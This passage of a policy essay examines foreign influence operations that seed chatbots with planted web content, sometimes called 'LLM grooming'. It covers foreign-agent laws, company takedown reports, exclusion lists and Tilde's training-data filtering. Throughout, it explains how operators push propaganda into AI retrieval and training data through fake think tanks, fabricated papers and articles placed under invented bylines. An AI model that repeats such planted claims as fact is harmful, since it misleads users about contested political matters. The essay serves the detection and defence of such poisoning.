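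AI companies could fix much of this without a new law. The Department of Justice publishes a searchable list of filings, showing the registrant, the foreign principal and a copy of the material for each. Clock Tower X had numbered about 170 batches of material there by early August 2026. A company could extract the web addresses from the filings, mark those sites in its search index and have its chatbot name the government whenever it uses one of them. This would take some work because the addresses are inside scanned documents, but far less than detecting an anonymous network.

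Congress could also require agents to put the notice in the first sentence of each article, where retrieval software is more likely to keep it. That would help with honest registrants, but an operator who hides his client would ignore the requirement.

### Defendants abroad and proof of intent

Prosecutors have mostly used interference and registration laws against people who tried to influence or monitor other people. In May 2024 British police charged three men over alleged work for Hong Kong's intelligence service. Veale, a solicitor, explains that the charges combined section 13 with the offence of assisting a foreign intelligence service. In 2023, in Australia's first interference conviction, a jury found that Di Sanh Duong had planned to influence a federal minister through a donation to a hospital. Neither case involved an AI system.

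In the American case closest to online propaganda, the Justice Department charged two RT employees in September 2024 with conspiring to violate FARA and to launder money, after nearly $10 million had gone to a Tennessee company that paid American commentators. Both employees were in Russia. Prosecution can also risk exposing sensitive information. In 2018 American prosecutors charged Concord, the Russian company accused of funding the Internet Research Agency's fake accounts. Concord had no assets or staff in the United States and so had little to lose from a trial. It hired American lawyers and demanded to see the evidence, and in 2020 the government dropped the charges against it, partly to protect sensitive information.

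Defendants within the reach of a country's courts are easier to try but may have a good defence on intent. A subcontractor who wrote articles for an invented institute might not know who paid for them. In Britain the prosecutor can argue that he ought to have known about the foreign power, but must still prove that he knew or intended the material to be misleading. FARA's criminal penalty requires a wilful violation, so someone who had never heard of the law can argue that he did not act wilfully. Payment records, contracts and messages would usually settle these questions, while the text of an article or a chatbot's output would not.

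In February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to limit criminal FARA charges to conduct resembling traditional espionage and otherwise focus on civil enforcement and guidance. An unregistered firm that seeded chatbots with content for a friendly government would therefore probably receive a letter or, at worst, face a civil lawsuit asking a court to make it register.

### The effect on journalists, campaigners and ordinary publishers

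Civil-liberties groups object that interference offences use terms such as "interests of the United Kingdom" that a government can stretch. A journalist who works for a foreign public broadcaster, or a charity with a foreign state grant, may already have the required link to a foreign power. They may avoid controversial subjects even if nobody would prosecute them. Supporters answer that prosecutors must prove every element of the offence, so an honest article with foreign funding is not a crime. This answer works for the British offence, which requires a misrepresentation, coercion or another crime. It is weaker for Australia, where secrecy can be enough instead, because journalists have legitimate reasons to keep some relationships secret.

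Critics also object to registers because governments have used the label "foreign agent" to discredit their opponents. Russia's law, which began in 2012 with organisations that received foreign money, forced independent media and human-rights groups to label themselves foreign agents. The European Court of Human Rights found in 2022 that the law violated freedom of association. Defenders of FARA reply that foreign money alone does not make someone an agent, since the person must act at the principal's request or under its direction. But "request" is vague, and American charities have complained for years that they cannot tell when cooperation makes them agents.

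Singapore's approach raises the most concern about executive power. The minister decides what to block, appeals go mainly to a special tribunal, and ordinary courts have a narrow role. The government argues that a campaign can do its damage within days and that open hearings would expose intelligence. Speed helps against a false story just before an election, but it is a poor reason to keep the evidence secret after the vote.

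A further objection in the case of chatbots is that a law could restrict ordinary publishing. Parscale says that correcting AI systems is ethical, and public broadcasters, charities and companies all try to make their pages easy for machines to find. A law against writing for crawlers would apply to the BBC World Service as much as to Clock Tower X. The existing offences avoid this problem by punishing deception and concealment. A government can therefore lawfully spend millions on getting its view into chatbots' answers, provided that its contractors put a truthful notice on pages that few people will open.

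## Integrity reports by companies and governments

Clock Tower X filed its contract with the US Justice Department, so anyone can read what it promised Israel. Covert operators don't file, so the public learns about them mainly from technology companies, which report on operations they find on their own services, and from agencies such as VIGINUM and the EEAS. Company reports mostly describe accounts, but an operator can seed a chatbot without having an account.

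### What a company report contains

After Russian operators used fake accounts during the 2016 American election, Facebook, now Meta, set the pattern for integrity reports by announcing the networks it removed. In 2018 it popularised the term *coordinated inauthentic behaviour*, which it defines as a coordinated effort to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal, in which fake accounts are central to the operation. The definition does not depend on whether the posts are true, so the company can remove a network without judging its opinions. A typical Meta notice gives the number of accounts, pages and groups removed, along with their follower numbers, advertising spending, main topics and likely country of origin.

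The Pravda network meets only part of this definition. Its sites behave like one automated system, which shows coordination, and they plausibly aim to manipulate debate about Ukraine. But the operation consists mainly of websites, and fake accounts play a minor part. Meta could remove accounts that share links to the sites and block the links on its platforms, but the sites would stay online for crawlers to collect.

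OpenAI adopted the format in 2024. Its *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* credited years of detailed reporting by social platforms and independent researchers with helping the company's investigators. OpenAI's reports usually describe who the operators appear to be, what they asked ChatGPT to do, what they did without it and how many people they reached. By October 2026 the company had exposed 30 covert influence operations, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

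Some evidence suggests that operators react to such reports. OpenAI (2025) described the return of Stop News, an operation that ran websites posing as news outlets in Africa and Britain. The report cited VIGINUM's finding that the operation's use of AI-generated images had fallen drastically since Meta and OpenAI published reports on it. The operators continued, but with more text.

### The think tank with a sovereignty index

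The August 2026 case concerned the International Burke Institute, the supposed Israeli think tank that people in Russia promoted with posts written by ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) shows that the posts were a small part of the operation. The institute's website claimed to have experts such as Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky. OpenAI checked 36 articles that the site linked to its experts and found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere. The site attributed one, from the Migration Policy Institute, to an Australian professor of food science. It also published a "sovereignty index" that rated countries on their independence, with reports that praised Russia and described France as being sold off in parts.

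OpenAI said the accounts "very likely originated in Russia". Decode39's *Russia's AI influence playbook reaches Italy* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not attribute the campaign to the Russian government or its intelligence services. OpenAI found signs that a few real people in Israel had represented the institute at conferences, but said it could not determine how they were connected to the operators. The Jerusalem Post reported that the institute rejected the allegations.

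OpenAI measured the campaign's reach on the Breakout Scale, a six-category scale that the researcher Ben Nimmo designed in 2020. An operation in category one stays on one platform and within its own circle of accounts. Higher categories require it to spread to other platforms, then to the news media, then to celebrities or politicians, and finally to provoke a government response or a risk of violence. OpenAI placed the institute at the lower end of category three. The institute's posts had few views, although the related Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

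The report does not mention content meant for AI systems. It says that OpenAI's models did not write the articles or the country reports, and it describes ChatGPT only as a tool for promoting them. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it took down a malicious Russian plan to spread misinformation* nevertheless said in its headline that the misinformation was to spread "on ChatGPT", which wrongly presents ChatGPT as the target.

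The website would still have suited seeding. It offered academic-looking pages and a numerical ranking on a subject with few competing rankings, so a chatbot asked how sovereign Italy is might well find it. The operators also tried to place fabricated papers by fictitious authors on genuine research-hosting sites. Meta discovered this after OpenAI shared information with it, according to Brandt in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*. Crawlers collect heavily from such sites, and a paper there is a more credible source for a chatbot than a page on an unknown think tank's website. The operators may equally have wanted to impress journalists, and neither company has published evidence of a plan to reach chatbots.

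OpenAI could have determined the effect from its own records. It runs ChatGPT's web search, so it should be able to count how often the model read a page from the institute's website. The published impact assessment covers social media views and Telegram followers but doesn't include that count.

### The Russian and Iranian fronts

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI reported two more operations in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. It called the Russian one "Dark Clark", after Mia Clark, the invented person through whom the operators apparently controlled a "Social Research Center" in Latin America. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, the centre presented itself as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora. It recruited local people who seem to have done real research without knowing who employed them.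 OpenAI saw links to Politology, also known as La Compania, which reportedly succeeded Yevgeny Prigozhin's influence operations, but it did not name a responsible group.

The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, but also used it for fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. In one report, they claimed to have used a false email address to tell schools in Lima to hold events that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles regard as responsible for massacres. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. OpenAI rated the operation category five, its highest rating so far, but warned that the operators had claimed credit for events in which they played no part.

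The Iranian operators in "Bogus Bylines" used seven invented journalists to offer online publications articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. They used ChatGPT to polish the English and draft the emails to editors. OpenAI found nearly 100 of the articles in about a dozen outlets, the earliest from July 2025. The articles were rated category four, while the operators' social media comments drew little engagement and were rated category two. OpenAI thought a likely explanation was that a commercial firm ran the operation for a client.

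These findings also concern the use of ChatGPT as a tool. The report's headings cover internal reporting, the research platform, the fakes, the planted articles and mass commenting, and neither Antoniuk nor Bot Mutiny mentions any attempt to influence chatbots. But the Iranian articles could reach chatbots more easily than anything on a Pravda site, because they appeared in publications with real editors and readers, and nothing about those publications would lead a search engine to treat them as unreliable.

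The Breakout Scale cannot measure how far a story spreads through chatbot answers, because its categories are based on spread from person to person and from one medium to the next. If a chatbot used an article in 50,000 answers but nobody shared it on social media, the operation would stay in category one unless a journalist or politician noticed it.

### No account to ban

OpenAI found the 2026 operations through the operators' accounts, but a seeding network does not need such accounts. Its traces are in other records, such as the list of pages that the search software fetched and the inventory of training text. The people who investigate abusive accounts do not necessarily examine those records.

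An AI company can sometimes see an operator both as a customer and as a publisher of websites that its search retrieves. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network that OpenAI calls a content farm. OpenAI can compare the text that ChatGPT wrote for such a customer with pages on the web, identify the websites that published it, and check whether ChatGPT's search has retrieved them. No AI company has this starting point when an operator writes with a downloaded model on a private server, as investigators believe CopyCop's did.

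Outsiders can test chatbots and search Common Crawl, but without the companies' records they cannot count the answers that real users received. Vetted researchers can request internal data only from services designated under the Digital Services Act.

Companies also have less reason to publish this information. A report on banned accounts shows a company catching wrongdoers, but a count of how often ChatGPT repeated a false Russian claim would show a fault in the product, and journalists, regulators and competitors would all quote it. Companies that publish nothing avoid this embarrassment, so the first to publish honest numbers would probably look like the worst offender.

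Reports by other technology companies have similar limits. In its regular bulletin on influence operations, Google lists the YouTube channels it has closed and the number of domains it has barred from Google News and Discover, its feed of suggested articles. The domain counts come closer to recording seeding, since seeding networks consist of websites. In 2024 Google said it had barred more than a thousand websites of Glassbridge, the group of Chinese public-relations firms. But a site barred from Google News may still appear in ordinary search results, and the bulletin does not cover what Gemini retrieved. Google reported separately in January 2025 on how influence operators used Gemini, with Iranians accounting for three quarters of the use. Microsoft usually publishes studies of particular groups, such as Storm-1516. Because it runs both Bing and Copilot, it could report how often each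 had shown a group's pages, but it does not normally do so.

### Shared vocabularies

Analysts need common terms to combine reports from different organisations. The DISARM catalogue provides them for operators' techniques. It has entries for search engine optimisation, exploiting data voids and flooding the information space, and analysts can use all of these to describe the Pravda network. Its entries on AI cover the production of content, such as machine-written text and deepfakes. It does not appear to have a separate entry for seeding AI systems, so analysts could give identical codes to an operation aimed at chatbots and one aimed at Google users.

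The EEAS does name the practice. The *EEAS FIMI Report Infographic*, the think tank Beyond the Horizon's summary of the 2026 report, lists "LLM grooming" with text generation and deepfakes among the uses of AI in 2025, and describes it as flooding the internet to influence training data. This description leaves out influence through retrieval, for which outside researchers have much better evidence. The infographic also classes grooming as a use of AI, although an operator can groom a chatbot with articles written by people.

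The EEAS's statistics come from counting posts and channels. It recorded 540 incidents in 2025 and attributed 29 percent of them to Russia and 6 percent to China. EUvsDisinfo, its project for exposing disinformation, reports that 10,500 channels and websites took part. Polskie Radio's *Social network X is the main channel of disinformation against the EU* (2026) reports that 88 percent of the content the EEAS analysed passed through X, out of about 43,000 pieces. The Pravda network publishes that many articles in less than three days, so the EEAS cannot have counted the network's full output. The figures are a reasonable guide to what its analysts collected on social media, but they give little idea of how much material on the web is available to crawlers.

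Adding seeding to these systems would not be hard. DISARM is open to proposals, and a new entry could separate attempts to enter training data from attempts to enter search results. The STIX data format already has standard fields for domain names and web addresses, and version 2.1 lets users define new types of record. Deciding when an analyst may use the new entry would be harder. If it required proof that the operator intended to influence AI systems, the Social Design Agency's leaked plans would qualify, but the Pravda network might not. An entry for observed effects, such as "a chatbot repeated the page", would avoid the dispute about intent.

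The AI Incident Database, a volunteer-edited collection of harms involving AI, includes entries on seeding. Its *Incident 1659* (2026), on the Israeli-funded website the Hanover Institute, lists the organisations involved and links to two press articles. Its entry on the Pravda network links to 27. These totals show how much the press wrote about each case, not which one misled more people.

The American foreign-agent register is more informative because it preserves dated copies of the seeded text. One filing contains Hanover Institute's *Do the Rothschilds Control the World's Banks?* (2026), which describes putting 20 questions about the Rothschild family to ChatGPT and to Reddit's search. ChatGPT rejected the conspiracy theory every time, while Reddit's results supported it by about seven to one. The register also records payments. The Guardian found that Havas had paid Clock Tower X $15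 million in six instalments by March 2026, which suggests that the contractor's December filing added $9 million to the original $6 million. No company report on a covert operation gives comparable financial detail, but the register depends on contractors choosing to comply.

### What a usable report would hold

A report on seeding should let another company act on it and let an outsider judge whether the action worked. The table shows what this would require for a network like Pravda.

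| Item | What the report would give | Who has the information |
|---|---|---|
| Domains | Every address and subdomain, with the dates when investigators first and last saw it active | Investigators; anyone can check |
| Likely operator | The name, the evidence and the degree of confidence | Governments, researchers |
| Retrieval | How often the search returned the pages, how often the model read them and how often it cited them, by language and month | The company that runs the chatbot |
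| Effect on answers | In a sample, the share that stated a planted claim as fact | The same company; outsiders in part |
| Training | How many of the pages passed the filters, and for which model | The developer |
| Action | Blocked, labelled or left alone, with the date and the result of a repeat test | Both companies |

The number of citations alone would be misleading, because a chatbot can use pages without citing them. Reports also need to give the total number of answers in each language. A thousand Pravda citations among ten million answers in English would be a smaller problem than 200 among 50,000 in Serbian, and a single figure for all languages would hide this difference.

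Publishing these figures would give contractors free audience data to impress their clients. The Russian operators in Latin America exaggerated their achievements to a superior, and a high official figure from OpenAI would serve them better than any exaggeration. A company could reduce this benefit by publishing only totals for a whole network, some months late. A low figure could hurt the contractor, since a client who learns that 15 million articles produced 300 answers may stop paying.

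A public report can also correct a chatbot's answers directly, because the chatbot may find it when searching the web. In August 2026 The Guardian asked ChatGPT for new research from the Hanover Institute. ChatGPT linked to four of the institute's reports, but it also warned of controversy over who funded the institute and linked to criticism from the Quincy Institute, an American think tank. The effect is limited, because a question only about hunger in Gaza, which doesn't name the institute, does not prompt the chatbot to search for information about the source. A report that lists the relevant domains in plain text would at least make such a search easy.

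Operators may change their sites after publicity, so investigators also need to save copies. The Guardian archived a file that the Hanover site offered to AI systems on 13 August. It was the unaltered standard file of Res, a company that helps businesses get chatbots to cite them. The site later replaced the file, and Res's name no longer appears on the site.

### Cooperation between AI companies

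In April 2026 an EU official, Chiara Zannini, called on AI companies to work together to detect LLM grooming, according to MLex's *Cooperate to detect ‘LLM grooming,’ EU official tells AI companies*. The same pages are available to every chatbot, so if one company identifies a new group of domains and shares its findings, all the others can use them, including small developers with no investigators.

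In the Burke Institute case, Meta acted on information from OpenAI, which shows that companies can act on each other's reports. Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, argues that AI companies should make such reporting routine, as social media companies did over the past decade. To counter seeding, the companies would have to share lists of websites, which is legally easier than sharing information about customers. Meta set a precedent by publishing thousands of domains used by Doppelgänger. But companies that jointly decide to exclude a publisher could face complaints under competition law, so it would be safer to share the evidence and decide separately.

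### Exclusion lists in search

An exclusion list names websites that a chatbot's search software, or the people who assemble training data, should ignore. GDI proposes a list of sites attributed to hostile state actors, updated as the operators change their domains. It calls this a partial solution, and in its small test, blocking did not make Claude less likely to agree with the claims tested.

The operations that OpenAI exposed in 2026 would be hard to put on such a list. The Iranian articles appeared in real publications, including Middle East Monitor in Britain and the community section of the American site Daily Kos. Blocking those sites would remove much legitimate writing, so the list would need individual web addresses or the seven false names. The Latin American centre published what seems to be original research by people who acted in good faith. A chatbot could reasonably use that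 work if it told the user who paid for it.

Text matching catches copies that a list of domains misses, but it would also produce errors with the Burke Institute. If a company treated everything on the institute's site as suspect and searched for the same text elsewhere, it would flag the real authors whose articles the institute had stolen. To avoid this, the software would need to establish which copy came first, but dates on web pages are easy to falsify.

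Operators can also evade a list by moving to new domains. Blocking is still useful, because a new domain lacks the links and history that help a page rank in search results. If the list is public, operators can check which sites to abandon. Keeping it secret would slow them down, but an honest publisher would not know its site was listed and could not appeal.

### What TildeOpen removed

*TildeOpen LLM* describes in unusual detail how the Latvian company Tilde filtered propaganda out of the training data for TildeOpen, its open model for 34 European languages. The developers first removed domains on public and private blacklists, including sites that Latvia's media regulator had restricted. They still found anti-Ukrainian and anti-Western material in the Russian text, so they sorted the Russian documents into 200 clusters using Latent Dirichlet Allocation, a statistical method that groups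 documents by the words they tend to share. They then deleted the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which contained about 5 percent of the Russian documents.

This method does not distinguish propaganda from the writing that opposes it. Independent Russian journalists, historians of Stalin's terror and Russian-speaking Ukrainians describing the invasion all use the same keywords as state media. The method would also have removed gay Russians' writing about their lives. The developers could reply that Russian censorship has left little of this writing to lose, and that the model can learn about the war from its other languages. This is a fair argument for a small team that could not read millions of documents. But the paper's tests measure grammar, comprehension and general knowledge, so they do not show whether the model became more accurate about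 Ukraine or just knew less in Russian.

The topic filter covered only Russian. The Pravda network publishes in dozens of languages, and its French or Latvian pages would have passed unless their domains were on a blacklist. Two ordinary quality rules may have worked better against the network. The developers dropped sources with more than four subdomains because these are usually spam, and the network has run many of its editions as subdomains of one address. They also removed documents made up mostly of paragraphs that had already appeared elsewhere in the data. These rules don't require judging anyone's politics, but they can also exclude material from a regional newspaper that prints agency reports.

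### Who decides what goes on the list

A government list of restricted websites has a legal basis and usually a right of appeal, but using it to filter training data extends its effect far beyond the government's territory. The Latvian regulator restricts websites for people in Latvia. Tilde applied the same list to its training data, so the restriction affects everyone who downloads the model, in any country. If a Latvian court later cleared one of the sites, its articles would still be missing from the model's training data until someone trained a new model.

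Lists based on official attributions also reflect officials' choices about whom to name. Compossible's *The Shadow FIMI OSINT Report* (2026), a partisan blog's answer to the EEAS, uses the EU's methods to accuse American and Israeli networks of interference and complains that the EU names mainly Russia and China. The report is weak evidence against particular networks, but its complaint about selection deserves an answer. A list built only from attributed Russian and Chinese operations would omit Clock Tower X, whose contract promises to influence chatbots, and might include a Russian site that nobody has shown to be seeding anything.

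The better criterion for exclusion is conduct, such as hiding a sponsor, using a false identity or mass copying under many names. It could cover any state's network but would not cover an openly partisan newspaper. A publisher could also get off the list by changing its conduct. For example, a company could have blocked the Hanover Institute while the institute hid its funding, then replaced the block with a label once the institute named its sponsor.

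The AI company will normally have to make the final decision, because it controls the search and training data and knows its product. It should publish its criteria, tell publishers when it blocks their sites, hear appeals and review each entry after a fixed period. It should require stronger evidence to delete a source from training data than to block it from search, because mistakes in training are much harder to correct. If a site is doubtful, the company could let the chatbot read it but require the chatbot to name the publisher and find independent support before stating a claim as fact.
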